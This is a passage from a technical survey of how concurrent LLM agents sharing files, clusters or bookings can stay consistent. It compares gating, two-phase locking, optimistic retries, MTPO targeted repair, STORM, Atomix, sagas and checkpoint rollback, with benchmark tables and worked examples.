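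With gating, agent B in the canary case would have had to propose the new deployment to agent A, which had already found that the image of `geo` was wrong. A could then have objected before B copied the image. Gating addresses one weakness of the messages in CooperBench, which agents could ignore while they carried on working. It also resembles the dining-philosophers runs in which discussion before each action almost eliminated deadlocks. The drawback is that agents can no longer write in parallel, so they can save time only by reading and reasoning in parallel.

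CoAct outperformed a single agent, parallel agents that didn't communicate, and teams that communicated freely, and it used tokens more efficiently than free discussion. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with tasks that change stored data. Only the last of these depends much on joint decisions about writes, so the overall gains may come more from the shared notes than from those decisions. Adding agents or using a stronger model didn't always improve the results.

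### Delay, lost parallel work and false refusals

A check by an ordinary program takes almost no time. LeaseGuard's decisions averaged 0.086 milliseconds. A check by a language model is much slower, and in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) it added 74% to the average running time. The system that Sah and colleagues tested used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent acting directly, although some of those tokens went to a separate planning step. Even with a fast gate, a refusal causes delay because the agent has to make another model call, which took one to three seconds in LeaseGuard.

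Losing parallel work is a far bigger drawback. Nikolaev sent the requests to the models one at a time and estimated how long each arrangement would have taken if the agents had worked in parallel. The last two columns show the total time and cost of all 90 runs divided by the number of runs that passed.

| Arrangement | Seconds per run | Cost per run, with planning | Seconds per working pair | Cost per working pair |
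|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no gate | 134 | $0.028 | 575 | $0.12 |
| Strict gate | 188 | $0.092 | 376 | $0.18 |
| Flexible gate | 172 | $0.085 | 775 | $0.38 |
| Serial, no gate | 181 | $0.025 | 363 | $0.05 |

Serial work was the fastest and cheapest way to get a working pair. The strict gate took slightly longer and cost nearly four times as much, mostly because of planning. But the test was designed so that half of the pairs conflicted. On clean pairs, parallel and serial work passed equally often, so working in parallel would have been the better choice. Whether a gate saves time therefore depends on how common conflicts are and how well the gate can identify them in advance.

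A false refusal blocks an action that would have done no harm, and even a rule that looks sensible can produce many of them. Of the four rules that Reddy and colleagues used, one was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules. One rule required agents to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying the customer, so no agent could have started. Another refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had completed their tasks.

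Yu and colleagues found the second fault by applying the rules to logs of agents that had worked without a gate. This method can reveal a bad rule without running the agents again, but it can't show how well they will do once the gate is on. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a refusal changes what the agent tries next, and that the old logs don't contain those attempts. To measure the gate's effect on performance, developers have to run the agents again with it in place.

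There is little evidence from everyday use. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) describes a gate similar to Claim Plane and reports on three weeks of its use in an outside project. Over 37 tasks, agents dealt with the gate's locks 44 times, and it refused two proposals, both correctly by Huang's account. This refusal rate is far lower than the flexible gate's, but the project wasn't a test of agents editing the same file at once. One burst of competing requests affected ten tasks and required a recovery from the log. Huang also warns that a gate that refuses whenever it is unsure may never admit some requests.

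## Can locks, retries or targeted repair keep agents consistent while they work at once?

A gate such as Claim Plane works only if agents can predict most of what they will change. Databases avoid the need for predictions by either locking each item while a transaction is using it, or letting transactions run freely and retrying the ones that conflicted. Both methods can keep agents consistent, but when Lyu and colleagues tested them on conflicting tasks, nearly all the time saved by working in parallel was lost. The researchers' own system, CoAgent, notifies an agent of what has changed and lets it repair its work. CoAgent kept most of the time saved, but it relies on the agent to judge each change correctly.

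### Locks and retries in a database

Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other transaction from locking it. A transaction takes locks in the first phase and releases them in the second, and once it has begun releasing locks it may not take any more. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, a transaction holds all its locks until it finishes.

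With the two doctors on call, each agent takes shared locks on both entries to count the doctors. Alice's agent then needs an exclusive lock on Alice's entry, but Bob's agent still holds a shared lock there. Bob's agent is stuck in the same way, so the two are deadlocked. The software picks one of them, say Bob's agent, undoes its work and releases its locks. Alice's agent finishes, then Bob's agent starts again, counts one doctor and leaves Bob on call.

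Optimistic concurrency control uses no locks and instead checks for conflicts when a transaction finishes. While the transaction runs, the software lists everything it reads and keeps its writes in a private buffer. At the end, the software checks whether another transaction has changed any item on the list since it was read. If none has, the software applies all the writes at once. Otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again. In the hospital example, both agents would count two doctors, and the first to finish would remove its doctor. The other would fail the check, start again and count one.

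### Why both methods suit agents badly

Delaying or repeating a database transaction that takes milliseconds loses little time. But an agent that locks a file and then reasons for three minutes stops everyone else from changing it during that time. Agents also read widely when they start, so they hold many shared locks, and two of them can deadlock as soon as they try to write.

An agent that reads many items is also more likely to fail the optimistic check, and a failure discards all of its reasoning along with its writes. When 16 agents wrote to one item in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), the software rejected 86.9% of the attempts. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, an agent with five attempts would succeed about half the time, and it would need 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Real conflicts tend to come in bursts, which would increase the number of attempts needed.

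Both methods also assume that the software can hold back or reverse a write. An agent repairing a live cluster has to see the effect of one change before it decides on the next, so the software can't hold the agent's changes in a buffer. Nobody can make a private copy of the cluster for the agent either. Locking needs no buffer, but after a deadlock the software has to undo what the losing agent has already done. Lyu and colleagues could test locking on a live cluster only because they had given every tool an undo operation.

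### An order fixed before the agents start

CoAgent's protocol, MTPO, puts the agents in a fixed order before any of them starts. The agents still run at the same time, but the protocol is designed to produce the same result as if they had run one after another in that order.

When A reads something that B has already changed, the software shows A the version without B's change. For files, it keeps a copy after every write. For something it can't copy, such as the list of running programs, it can save what a read would have returned after each write. If neither is possible, it undoes B's change, lets A read, and asks B whether to make the change again. But B sees everything A has written so far.

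If A later changes something that B has already read, the software adds a notice to B's context before B's next step. B decides whether the change matters to its plan. If A only added a line to a log, B can carry on. If A changed a setting that B copied, B redoes the work that depended on the setting and keeps the rest. A never receives a notice about B's work.

The software also has to deal with late writes, where B changes an item before A does. Suppose x is 100, A's task is to add 10 to x, B's is to halve it, and B writes first.

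| Step | Value of x |
|---|---|
| Start | 100 |
| B halves x | 50 |
| A's addition arrives, and the software undoes B's halving | 100 |
| The software adds 10 | 110 |
| The software halves x again | 55 |

If the software had simply added 10 to the 50, the result would have been 60. The agents would also get 60 by working in the opposite order, so that result would be acceptable if x were all they shared. But the order has to be the same for everything they share. If B had also relied on something A wrote, A would have to come before B for that item and after B for x, so the run would match neither order.

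The steps are different if B read 100, worked out the answer itself and stored 50, which is a blind write. B's write comes after A's addition in the fixed order and would have overwritten it anyway, so the software records the addition and leaves x at 50. B also gets a notice because A has changed a value that B read. B should then work out the new answer and store 55.

Some actions, such as sending an email, have no inverse, so the software holds them until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

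### Why notifying everyone can loop forever

Lyu and colleagues show that if agents have no set order and each is notified whenever its information changes, the updates can go on forever. Suppose x and y are both 80, A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. Each agent's update changes the value the other agent uses, which triggers another update.

| Round | A sets x to | B sets y to |
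|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

In the first round, both agents read 80 and store 40. Each then gets a notice that the number it used has changed, so it halves again, which makes the other's answer out of date. Neither agent ever finishes, even though both respond correctly to every notice.

If the order is fixed and A comes first, A reads 80, sets x to 40 and finishes. B receives a notice that x is now 40, sets y to 20 and also finishes. Running A and then B would give the same result. Notices can't loop because they only go to agents later in the order.

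With a fixed order, though, B's work can't be treated as final until A has finished, because A may still change something that B relied on. With many agents, a slow one near the front could repeatedly reopen later agents' work and would delay all their emails. The tests used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how serious this becomes with more.

### What the proof assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that MTPO makes a run serializable. It rests on three assumptions about the agents.

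- Each agent completes its task when it runs alone from a suitable starting state. Whoever sets the tasks must ensure that every order gives each agent such a state.
- Each agent acts on shared state only through registered tools, and each tool touches only the items it has declared. The agent takes in any waiting notice before its next action.
- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change undermines its plan, and redoes exactly the work that depended on the old value.

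We can place every read and write at its agent's position in the order, because the software has already moved late writes there and, by the third assumption, an agent that has repaired its work ends up in the state it would have reached if it had read the right value originally. Every dependency then runs from an earlier agent to a later one, so the dependencies can't form a loop.

The result holds once every agent has finished and no notices are waiting. Before that, a customer or another program could read a value that the software is about to reverse.

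The second assumption is hard to meet because agents often work through a command line, where the software can't tell in advance what a command will read or change. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that builds tools on request and can inspect the system but not alter it. This agent built 25 tools over 71 cluster-repair tasks from AIOpsLab. The agent using them completed 63 tasks and cost 14% less than an agent with an ordinary command line, which completed 45. The gain had little to do with conflicts, since these tasks don't compete with each other. For example, a tool for listing network ports prompted the agent to compare the ports. A language model writes each tool's declaration, so the proof depends on that model making no mistakes.

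The third assumption has no counterpart in a database, which doesn't rely on a transaction's judgement. In five of the 100 test runs, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, but they haven't tested that. Larger teams would also send more notices. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, it would have a 64% chance of misjudging at least one in 20.

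### Ten staged conflicts

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on their ten staged pairs of tasks, where only 13% of uncoordinated runs had ended in an acceptable state. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model. The table gives the average speed and token use across the ten pairs, and the time for one run of the canary case.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Canary case |
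|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1 | 1 | 50.2 seconds |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 31.8 seconds, wrong result |
| Locking | 1.04 | higher | 53.1 seconds |
| Retrying | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 seconds |
| Repair (MTPO) | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 seconds |

Repair was nearly as fast as running the agents without coordination. Its correctness was about 5% below that of taking turns, which matches the five misjudged notices. Locking and retrying also made most runs correct but saved almost no time. On average, locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, and retrying restarted an agent 0.95 times per run.

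The canary case shows how locking caused delay. Both agents took shared locks on much of the cluster. At about 16 seconds, the repairing agent needed to change `geo`, which the canary agent had locked, and the canary agent needed to add a deployment to a list that the repairing agent had locked. The software stopped the canary agent and discarded its work, so that agent had to wait for the other to finish before starting over.

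With retries, the canary agent worked to the end and then failed the check, because it had read all three deployments that the other agent was repairing. It discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again. Elsewhere, Lyu and colleagues describe their retry method as stopping an agent at the first conflict. Stopping there would have wasted about half as much work in this run, so the result may make retries look worse than they need to be.

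Under MTPO, the software notified the canary agent when the other agent corrected `geo` at 15.7 seconds. The canary agent reread the image, changed it on the canary and left everything else alone. It finished the repair 6.4 seconds after the correction.

All ten pairs were certain to conflict if the timing was unlucky, which is the worst case for locks and retries. When agents rarely touch the same things, an optimistic check will usually pass and add almost no overhead. The results therefore support targeted repair for tasks that often conflict, but they don't show that it is worth the added complexity for ordinary work.

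### Rejecting one write instead of a whole task

Retrying takes less work if the software checks each write as it happens, because the agent then has to redo only one step. Khan's S-Bus does this for pieces of text that agents share over a network. It logs the version of every piece an agent fetches and rejects a write if any of those pieces has since changed.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which does the same for agents that edit code in one shared folder. STORM gives every file a version number and accepts a write only if all the files the agent has read are still at the versions it saw. An agent whose write is rejected receives the current file, the changes since it last looked and a list of other files that have changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's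 work. Yang and colleagues list this kind of detailed feedback as an alternative to simply telling the agent to retry, and note that it helps only if the model is good enough to use it.

Neither S-Bus nor STORM would have fixed the canary, because `geo` changed only after the second agent had copied its image, and they don't notify an agent of changes made after it has written. Khan also says that S-Bus doesn't detect new items that an earlier search would have returned, and STORM tracks only files that an agent has opened. Both would therefore have accepted the repairing agent's changes even though its list of deployments was missing the canary, unless someone had stored that list as an item with its own version.

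*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups several tool calls into one transaction, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a car and then emailing a confirmation. It records what the agent reads and changes, and closes the record when the calls are complete. It waits until all earlier work on the same items has finished, then checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it reverses what it can and the agent tries again. If not, it makes the changes final and sends the email.

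In one test, four simulated agents worked on the same shop order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address.

| Method | Broken results per run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 |
| Lock during each tool call | 4.91 | 0 |
| Lock from reading to writing | 0 | 112 milliseconds |
| Optimistic check and retry | 0 | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 |

A lock on each call made almost no difference, because the agent released it after reading the order and could still write a decision based on old information. To be useful, a lock has to last through the reasoning between the read and the write. The longer lock did, but it also made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

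Mohammadi and colleagues present Atomix's lack of rejected commits as an advantage over the optimistic check, which had thousands. But Atomix also aborts and retries transactions with outdated information, so its agents may still have repeated work. In a broader test that added random tool failures, 84% of runs were free of errors with Atomix, 82% with optimistic checks and 81% with the longer lock. Those differences could easily be due to chance. Atomix's clearer advantage is that it handles emails as well as stored data. It sent none of the 500 emails it should have withheld, while a system that relied on reversing mistakes afterwards sent 400.

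### Reads that the software cannot see

All of these systems depend on tracking what each agent has read. Khan found that 73.9% of the references agents made to shared text were invisible to S-Bus, meaning the agent hadn't fetched the text during the same step. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across projects. Lyu and colleagues cite the overall figure as a weakness of S-Bus.

The figure overstates the problem. An agent may fetch a database design at step 5 and use it again from its context at step 12. S-Bus records no read at step 12, but its log still holds the version from step 5, so it will detect any change to the design since then. Of the pieces agents reported using in a later run of the same tasks, they had fetched 44.3% during the same step and another 55.5% earlier, so the log covered 99.8%.

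That figure relies on the agents' own reports of what they used. In a related test, a human annotator judged 49% of such reports to be false, and a language model classified 32% as false. Khan concludes that the true coverage is below 70%, but this doesn't follow, because removing the false reports from the count would still leave nearly all the true ones in the log. The main uncertainty is how much text the agents used without reporting it, which Khan's figures don't measure.

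Other gaps arise when actions bypass the software. STORM checks edits made with its own file tool, but it detects changes an agent makes from the command line only after they happen. Atomix relies on developers to describe what each tool reads and changes. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made those descriptions too narrow, 66 broken results got through in 200 trials. When they wrongly labelled emails as reversible, 300 of 500 unwanted emails went out. Descriptions that are too broad are safer because they only make agents wait or retry more than necessary.

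### Do fewer stale writes mean better work?

A check can stop every stale write without necessarily improving what the agents produce. Khan had groups of four GPT-4o mini agents design a data system, with each agent responsible for one part and reading the others. With S-Bus's check off, 590 of 639 writes relied on something that had since changed. With it on, S-Bus accepted no such writes out of 638, and the agents recovered from about 15 rejections per trial by rereading and retrying. Khan didn't measure whether the designs were better.

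In a different test, where each agent again had its own piece of text, a language model judged all 600 results coherent whether the check was on or off. When all four agents wrote to one shared piece, the judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. Without the check, agents overwrote each other and only a quarter of their contributions survived. With it, more than half survived, including some that disagreed about the same point. For example, one agent might set a portfolio's share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. Preventing lost updates preserves more of the agents' work, but somebody still has to choose between incompatible contributions.

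There is better evidence that STORM improves agents' work, though most of it compares STORM with other teams of agents. A manager divided each project among two to four agents, which either shared one folder under STORM or worked in separate Git worktrees and merged their changes afterwards. The table gives average scores on the two benchmarks that Geng and Neubig also used.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
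|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Commit0-Lite, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Commit0-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| PaperBench, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| PaperBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 55.8% | 66.5% |

STORM beat separate worktrees every time, but on Commit0-Lite it beat a single agent only with Claude. It still passed a larger share of all the tests than the single agent with every model, because it did well on some of the largest projects. Worktrees did worse here than in Geng and Neubig's own study, where they beat a single agent on Commit0-Lite, so the ranking depends partly on the model and the set-up.

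Much of STORM's lead came from the short comments agents had to write above each block of code they changed, saying what it was for, rather than from its version checks. Without the comments, Claude's average on Commit0-Lite fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, which removes more than half of the lead over worktrees. Its share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, hardly above the 24.6% for worktrees. The comments seem to share each agent's intent in a way that other agents can't easily miss, since they see them whenever they open the file.

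STORM's average rose from 71.3% with two agents to 87.1% with up to eight, while the total time stayed about the same. Most of that rise came between two and four agents, but the share of all tests passed rose most between four and eight, mainly because of two large projects. Liu and colleagues think the way the manager divides the work limits larger teams more than STORM itself does. The share of first tasks that overlapped with another agent's files was 21.7% with four agents and 35.1% with eight. In nearly all runs that still failed some tests, agents had changed files outside their assignments, or several had edited the same file. STORM had accepted those edits because each was based on current files. Because STORM tracks whole files, it also rejects harmless edits when two agents work on separate functions in the same file.

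### Who decides whether a change matters?

Version numbers show that something has changed but not whether the change affects an agent's plan. CoAgent leaves that decision to the agent. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tracking State Footprints* that agents can resolve conflicts that would force a database to abort a transaction. But they argue that any guarantee must come from ordinary software, because a model may be wrong. They want the software to record what each task reads and writes and to put conflicting tasks in order.

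They tried this by hand on one change to Django. Running the tasks in parallel in their planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but the code no longer worked because the plan had missed some dependencies. They showed the failed plan to a planning agent, which found the missing dependencies and wrote a new plan. The new plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as running the tasks one by one. The test covered only this one change, and the comparison seems to leave out the time spent on the failed attempt.

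Software can also check by itself whether some changes affect a decision, if developers write down what the decision depends on. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100 and then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund is still allowed, but the software has to stop it if the limit falls to £50 or another agent has already paid the refund. A plain version check would make the agent start again in every case.

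The team ran 15 such cases thousands of times each. A plain version check forced a new plan after all 84,000 harmless changes. Software that checked only the written conditions forced no new plans after these changes and still stopped every harmful action. No language model took part, and the developers who wrote the conditions also defined the right answers, so the test shows only that the software applies its rules correctly. The conditions are easy to write for a refund, which depends on five facts, but they would be much harder to write for an edit to a large program, where the agent may not know what its change depends on until something breaks.

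## What can be undone after a conflict, and what cannot?

Locks, retries and targeted repair all depend on undoing some of an agent's work. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after a conflict or failure. It works well for private files and settings, but much less well once people or other agents have acted on an agent's changes.

### Memory, workflows and the outside world

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information from one task to the next. It distinguishes three operations that are all called rollback: restoring an agent's own memory, reversing the steps of a half-finished workflow, and reversing effects in the outside world.

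An agent's memory is the easiest thing to restore, because software can cut the context back to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats this as always possible, although the time and tokens already spent cannot be recovered. Mraz and colleagues point out, however, that nobody can exactly regenerate a context lost in a crash, because a model produces different text each time it runs.

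Suppose an agent organising a conference reserves a hall and emails the speakers, then receives notice that another agent has changed the date. Cutting back the first agent's context removes the record of both actions without undoing either. Cancelling the hall reverses one step of the workflow, but the speakers have already read the email.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A public post fails the last condition once somebody has read it, even if the agent can delete it.

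Two researchers rated 536 tools that agents can use and judged that 333 of them leave nothing to undo. They put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others changed to harder to undo.

### A saga for a trip to Germany

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to handle long database transactions that hold up shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of small ones. Each takes effect immediately, and other transactions can run in between. If the sequence can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions for the completed steps. A compensating action is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, as a cancellation does for a booking.

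Each step T<sub>i</sub> has a compensating action C<sub>i</sub>. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order, from C<sub>j−1</sub> back to C<sub>1</sub>.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, which needs five bookings: a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. Suppose the first flight costs $700 with a $100 cancellation fee, the Berlin hotel costs $500 with free cancellation, and the train turns out to be full.

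| Step | Action | Bookings in force | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T<sub>1</sub> | Book the flight to Berlin | flight | $700 |
| T<sub>2</sub> | Book the Berlin hotel | flight, hotel | $1,200 |
| T<sub>3</sub> | Try to book the train, which fails | flight, hotel | $1,200 |
| C<sub>2</sub> | Cancel the hotel | flight | $700 |
| C<sub>1</sub> | Cancel the flight | none | $100 |

The last two bookings are never attempted, so they don't need to be cancelled. Cancellations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also describes software that logs each action and reverses the latest first, so the model doesn't have to work out what to undo.

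The traveller has no bookings and has lost $100, and the same flight may cost more tomorrow. Cancelling everything may also have been unnecessary, since a bus to Cologne would have saved the trip. Chang and Geng therefore record which bookings depend on which, so that the system can replan only the affected part. Their follow-up, *ALAS* (2025), pairs each agent with a second agent that attempts a local repair first.

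A saga doesn't isolate agents from each other. Between T<sub>2</sub> and C<sub>2</sub>, the hotel has one fewer room available. If that was the last room, another agent may see that the hotel is full and book a worse hotel across town. Cancelling the first booking frees the room but doesn't notify the other agent. Sagas only clean up after a workflow fails, so a separate mechanism has to keep workflows from interfering with each other.

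### What SagaLLM adds, and how little its tests cover

SagaLLM has three parts. The context part stores, outside the model, the current itinerary, the dependencies between bookings, and a log of actions. The log records the reason for each action and how to reverse it. In the validation part, separate agents check each result against the constraints. The transaction part pairs every action with a compensating action, which it runs when a check fails.

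In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems. Two were ordinary scheduling problems, and the other two added a disruption.

In one planning problem, a family must eat Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., and someone must stay home while the turkey is in the oven. Then one flight arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, cut the time for preparing side dishes from two hours to 90 minutes, and moved dinner to 6:30. The plan from o1 met all the constraints, but it added 30 minutes for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

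In the other, Pat collects two friends from the airport before a wedding photograph at 3 p.m. At 1 p.m., an accident triples all journey times to and from the airport. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but didn't change Pat's driving time. DeepSeek R1 had Pat set out for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. The group then reached the wedding 55 minutes late. GPT-4o made similar mistakes.

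DeepSeek replanned something that had already happened, and that kind of error makes a rollback dangerous. SagaLLM guards against it with a log of completed actions that later planning can't rewrite.

Chang and Geng say that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but o1's plan also got everyone to the photograph on time. They object that o1 didn't work out whether Pat had already passed the accident. They explain how SagaLLM would recalculate the journey but don't print a schedule it produced. They give single example schedules from the models, with no repeated runs or success rates. None of the four problems involves making a booking and then cancelling it, so the tests provide some evidence about memory and checking but almost none about compensation.

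### Tools that come with their own reversal

CoAgent, the system that notifies agents of changes and lets them repair their work, needs a way to undo writes that arrive in the wrong order. Lyu and colleagues therefore build every tool that writes, such as one that deletes a database, in three stages.

1. **Prepare.** The tool copies the database's structure and all its rows into a temporary folder.
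2. **Execute.** It deletes the database.
3. **Reverse.** If the software later needs to undo the deletion, a script recreates the database from the copy.

The rows have to be copied before the agent deletes them, because nothing can reconstruct them once they are gone. The software discards the copy when the agent's work becomes final, so the deletion can't be reversed after that.

Most tools need much less preparation. To reverse a change in the number of running copies of a service, the software only has to save the old number. When CoAgent built its own tools for the cluster-repair tasks, all 12 that could write had a reverse script that would run. This is good evidence that changes to cluster settings can be reversed, since those settings usually have an old value to restore. But a reversal restores only the stored state. If customers couldn't place orders while a database was missing,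 recreating the database doesn't recover the lost orders.

Payments and mail sent outside the system cannot be reversed, so CoAgent holds them until every agent earlier in its fixed order has finished.

Suppose agent B, which comes after agent A in the order, is preparing a quote for a customer. B reads a price of £40 from a price list, and A then corrects it to £45. If the quote is still a file, B gets a notice and changes the number, but if B has already emailed it, the customer may have accepted it. If B waits to email the quote until A and any other agents ahead of it have finished, none of them can change the price after B sends it. Waiting doesn't help if B misreads the price.

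Lyu and colleagues class all payments as irreversible, while Chang and Geng accept cancelling a paid booking and losing the fee. These positions are compatible because a refund returns most of the money without restoring the original situation. Waghmare and Sufi put actions in a separate class if undoing them leaves a limited difference that the person the agent works for accepts. Someone has to decide what difference is acceptable for each tool, and a $100 loss may be acceptable on one trip but not on each of a thousand trips.

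### Undoing a change that others have used

A warehouse has 100 units of a product. Agent A adds 20 for a delivery, and agent B then sells some. The delivery turns out to have gone to a different warehouse, so the software has to withdraw A's change. The table compares two ways to do this.

| | B sells 30 | B sells 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock after A's addition | 120 | 120 |
| Stock after B's sale | 90 | 10 |
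| Restore the value saved before A's change | 100 | 100 |
| Subtract the 20 that A added | 70 | −10 |

Restoring the saved value erases B's sale, so the rollback causes a lost update. Subtracting 20 instead gives the right stock count if B sold 30 units. If B sold 110, the count becomes negative because B has sold ten units that never existed. Changing the count can't fix that, so the company has to buy more stock or disappoint a customer.

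Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in small tests with text files, where somebody else edited the file after the agent. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file always recovered the original text and destroyed the later edit. Merging worked better. When the two edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the other person's. It left overlapping edits for somebody to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect rollback.

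The other agent may also have read the change without overwriting it. If A reserves room 5 and B sends out invitations that name it, withdrawing A's reservation makes the invitations wrong. Mraz and colleagues want each task to have a record of its reads and writes, which they call its state footprint. It covers the agent's own context, the software that coordinates the agents, and outside services. Software could use these records to find tasks that depend on a change. Undoing A's task would then mean reversing A's writes and dealing with every task that read them. Unrelated tasks, such as ordering stationery, could continue.

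B can't recall the invitations, but it can send a correction, which is a compensating action. The correction works only if the guests read it in time.

Footprints could also make rollback spread too far. Agents read far more than they use, so a strict rule might undo most of a day's work because of one early mistake. Mraz and colleagues suggest that agents could sometimes repair the affected parts instead, but they leave open when the software should allow that. They have proposed this kind of tracking but haven't built it yet.

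### When only part of the system goes back

Developers often prepare for failures by saving checkpoints, copies of a system's state from which it can resume. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that do this and found that some save the conversation and the workflow's progress, some save the project's files, and some save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs.

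Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, edits some files at 10:05, emails a supplier to order parts at 10:10, and restores the checkpoint at 10:15. The table shows which moment each part of the system reflects afterwards.

| Part of the system | Conversation checkpoint | File checkpoint | Virtual machine checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's conversation | 10:00 | depends on the product | 10:00 if stored on the machine |
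| Project files | 10:15 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Running programs | 10:15 | 10:15 | 10:00 |
| Supplier's mailbox | 10:15 | 10:15 | 10:15 |

In the model Wu and colleagues use, a restored system combines the parts saved in the checkpoint, the parts the checkpoint left out, and the current outside world. Each part can match some real moment even though the combination never existed before.

A rollback may return the agent's memory to 10:00 while the emailed order stays sent. The agent then has no record of the order, so it may send it again, or choose a different supplier and leave the company with two deliveries. Restoring the files but not the memory can also cause trouble. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore their files while keeping the task history. If the tests passed at 10:12, the agent may continue as if the current files had passed, although the tests ran on files that the rollback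 has since replaced.

A larger checkpoint reduces these mismatches but can't include the supplier, so the software also needs a record of outside actions that survives the rollback. Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool result, so that a restarted task reuses them up to the point of failure instead of generating new ones. Each request would also carry an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. This prevents duplicate orders, but a restored agent that changes its mind could still place a different order under a new key.

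### What outside services would have to offer

Many of these difficulties arise because services were designed for people, who make few requests and seldom abandon them halfway. Mraz and colleagues list five things that services could offer agents. The table illustrates them with hotel examples.

| What the service would offer | What it would mean for a hotel |
|---|---|
| A way to reverse everything done under one task's identifier | One request cancels all the rooms for a trip |
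| Writes that stay provisional until confirmed, or that have a compensating action | The hotel holds a room until the train is booked |
| Writes that depend on what the agent read | The booking goes through only if the price is unchanged |
| A declaration of whether each operation is read-only, repeatable or reversible, and how to reverse it | The booking tool states how and when to cancel |
| Cheap private copies of the data, with a merge that reports conflicts | Several agents try out room plans before one takes effect |

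Provisional writes would have helped most in the trip to Germany. The agent would have held the flight and the hotel, found the train full, and let both holds lapse without a fee. But nobody else can book a room while it is held, and an agent may work for hours. Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a service should wait before it cancels a hold.

Some tools are already labelled as read-only or potentially destructive, but these labels are a rough guide at best. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their own classes, the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. The labels also cannot show that an action can be compensated for but not fully reversed, as is the case for most bookings.

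### How often developers build and test rollback

Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 27 include any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 included rollback, and only 9.5% of those from 2026 did. The exact number is uncertain because, when two people classified a sample separately, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. Such disagreements are too small to explain the difference between 27 and 269.

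The 27 also include all three kinds of undoing, so fewer than 27 can reverse an outside effect. Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after stored information went wrong. They mention newer attempts to measure recovery, but these cover an agent's memory and reasoning, not its payments or emails.

Their survey is about agents with lasting memory, so the share may differ for systems that coordinate agents on code or servers. CoAgent had to reverse writes in its tests, but Lyu and colleagues scored the final state of each run and didn't report how often the reversals worked. Each of those tests used two agents. With more, one withdrawn change could affect several other agents, each of which may have passed it on before the reversal began.
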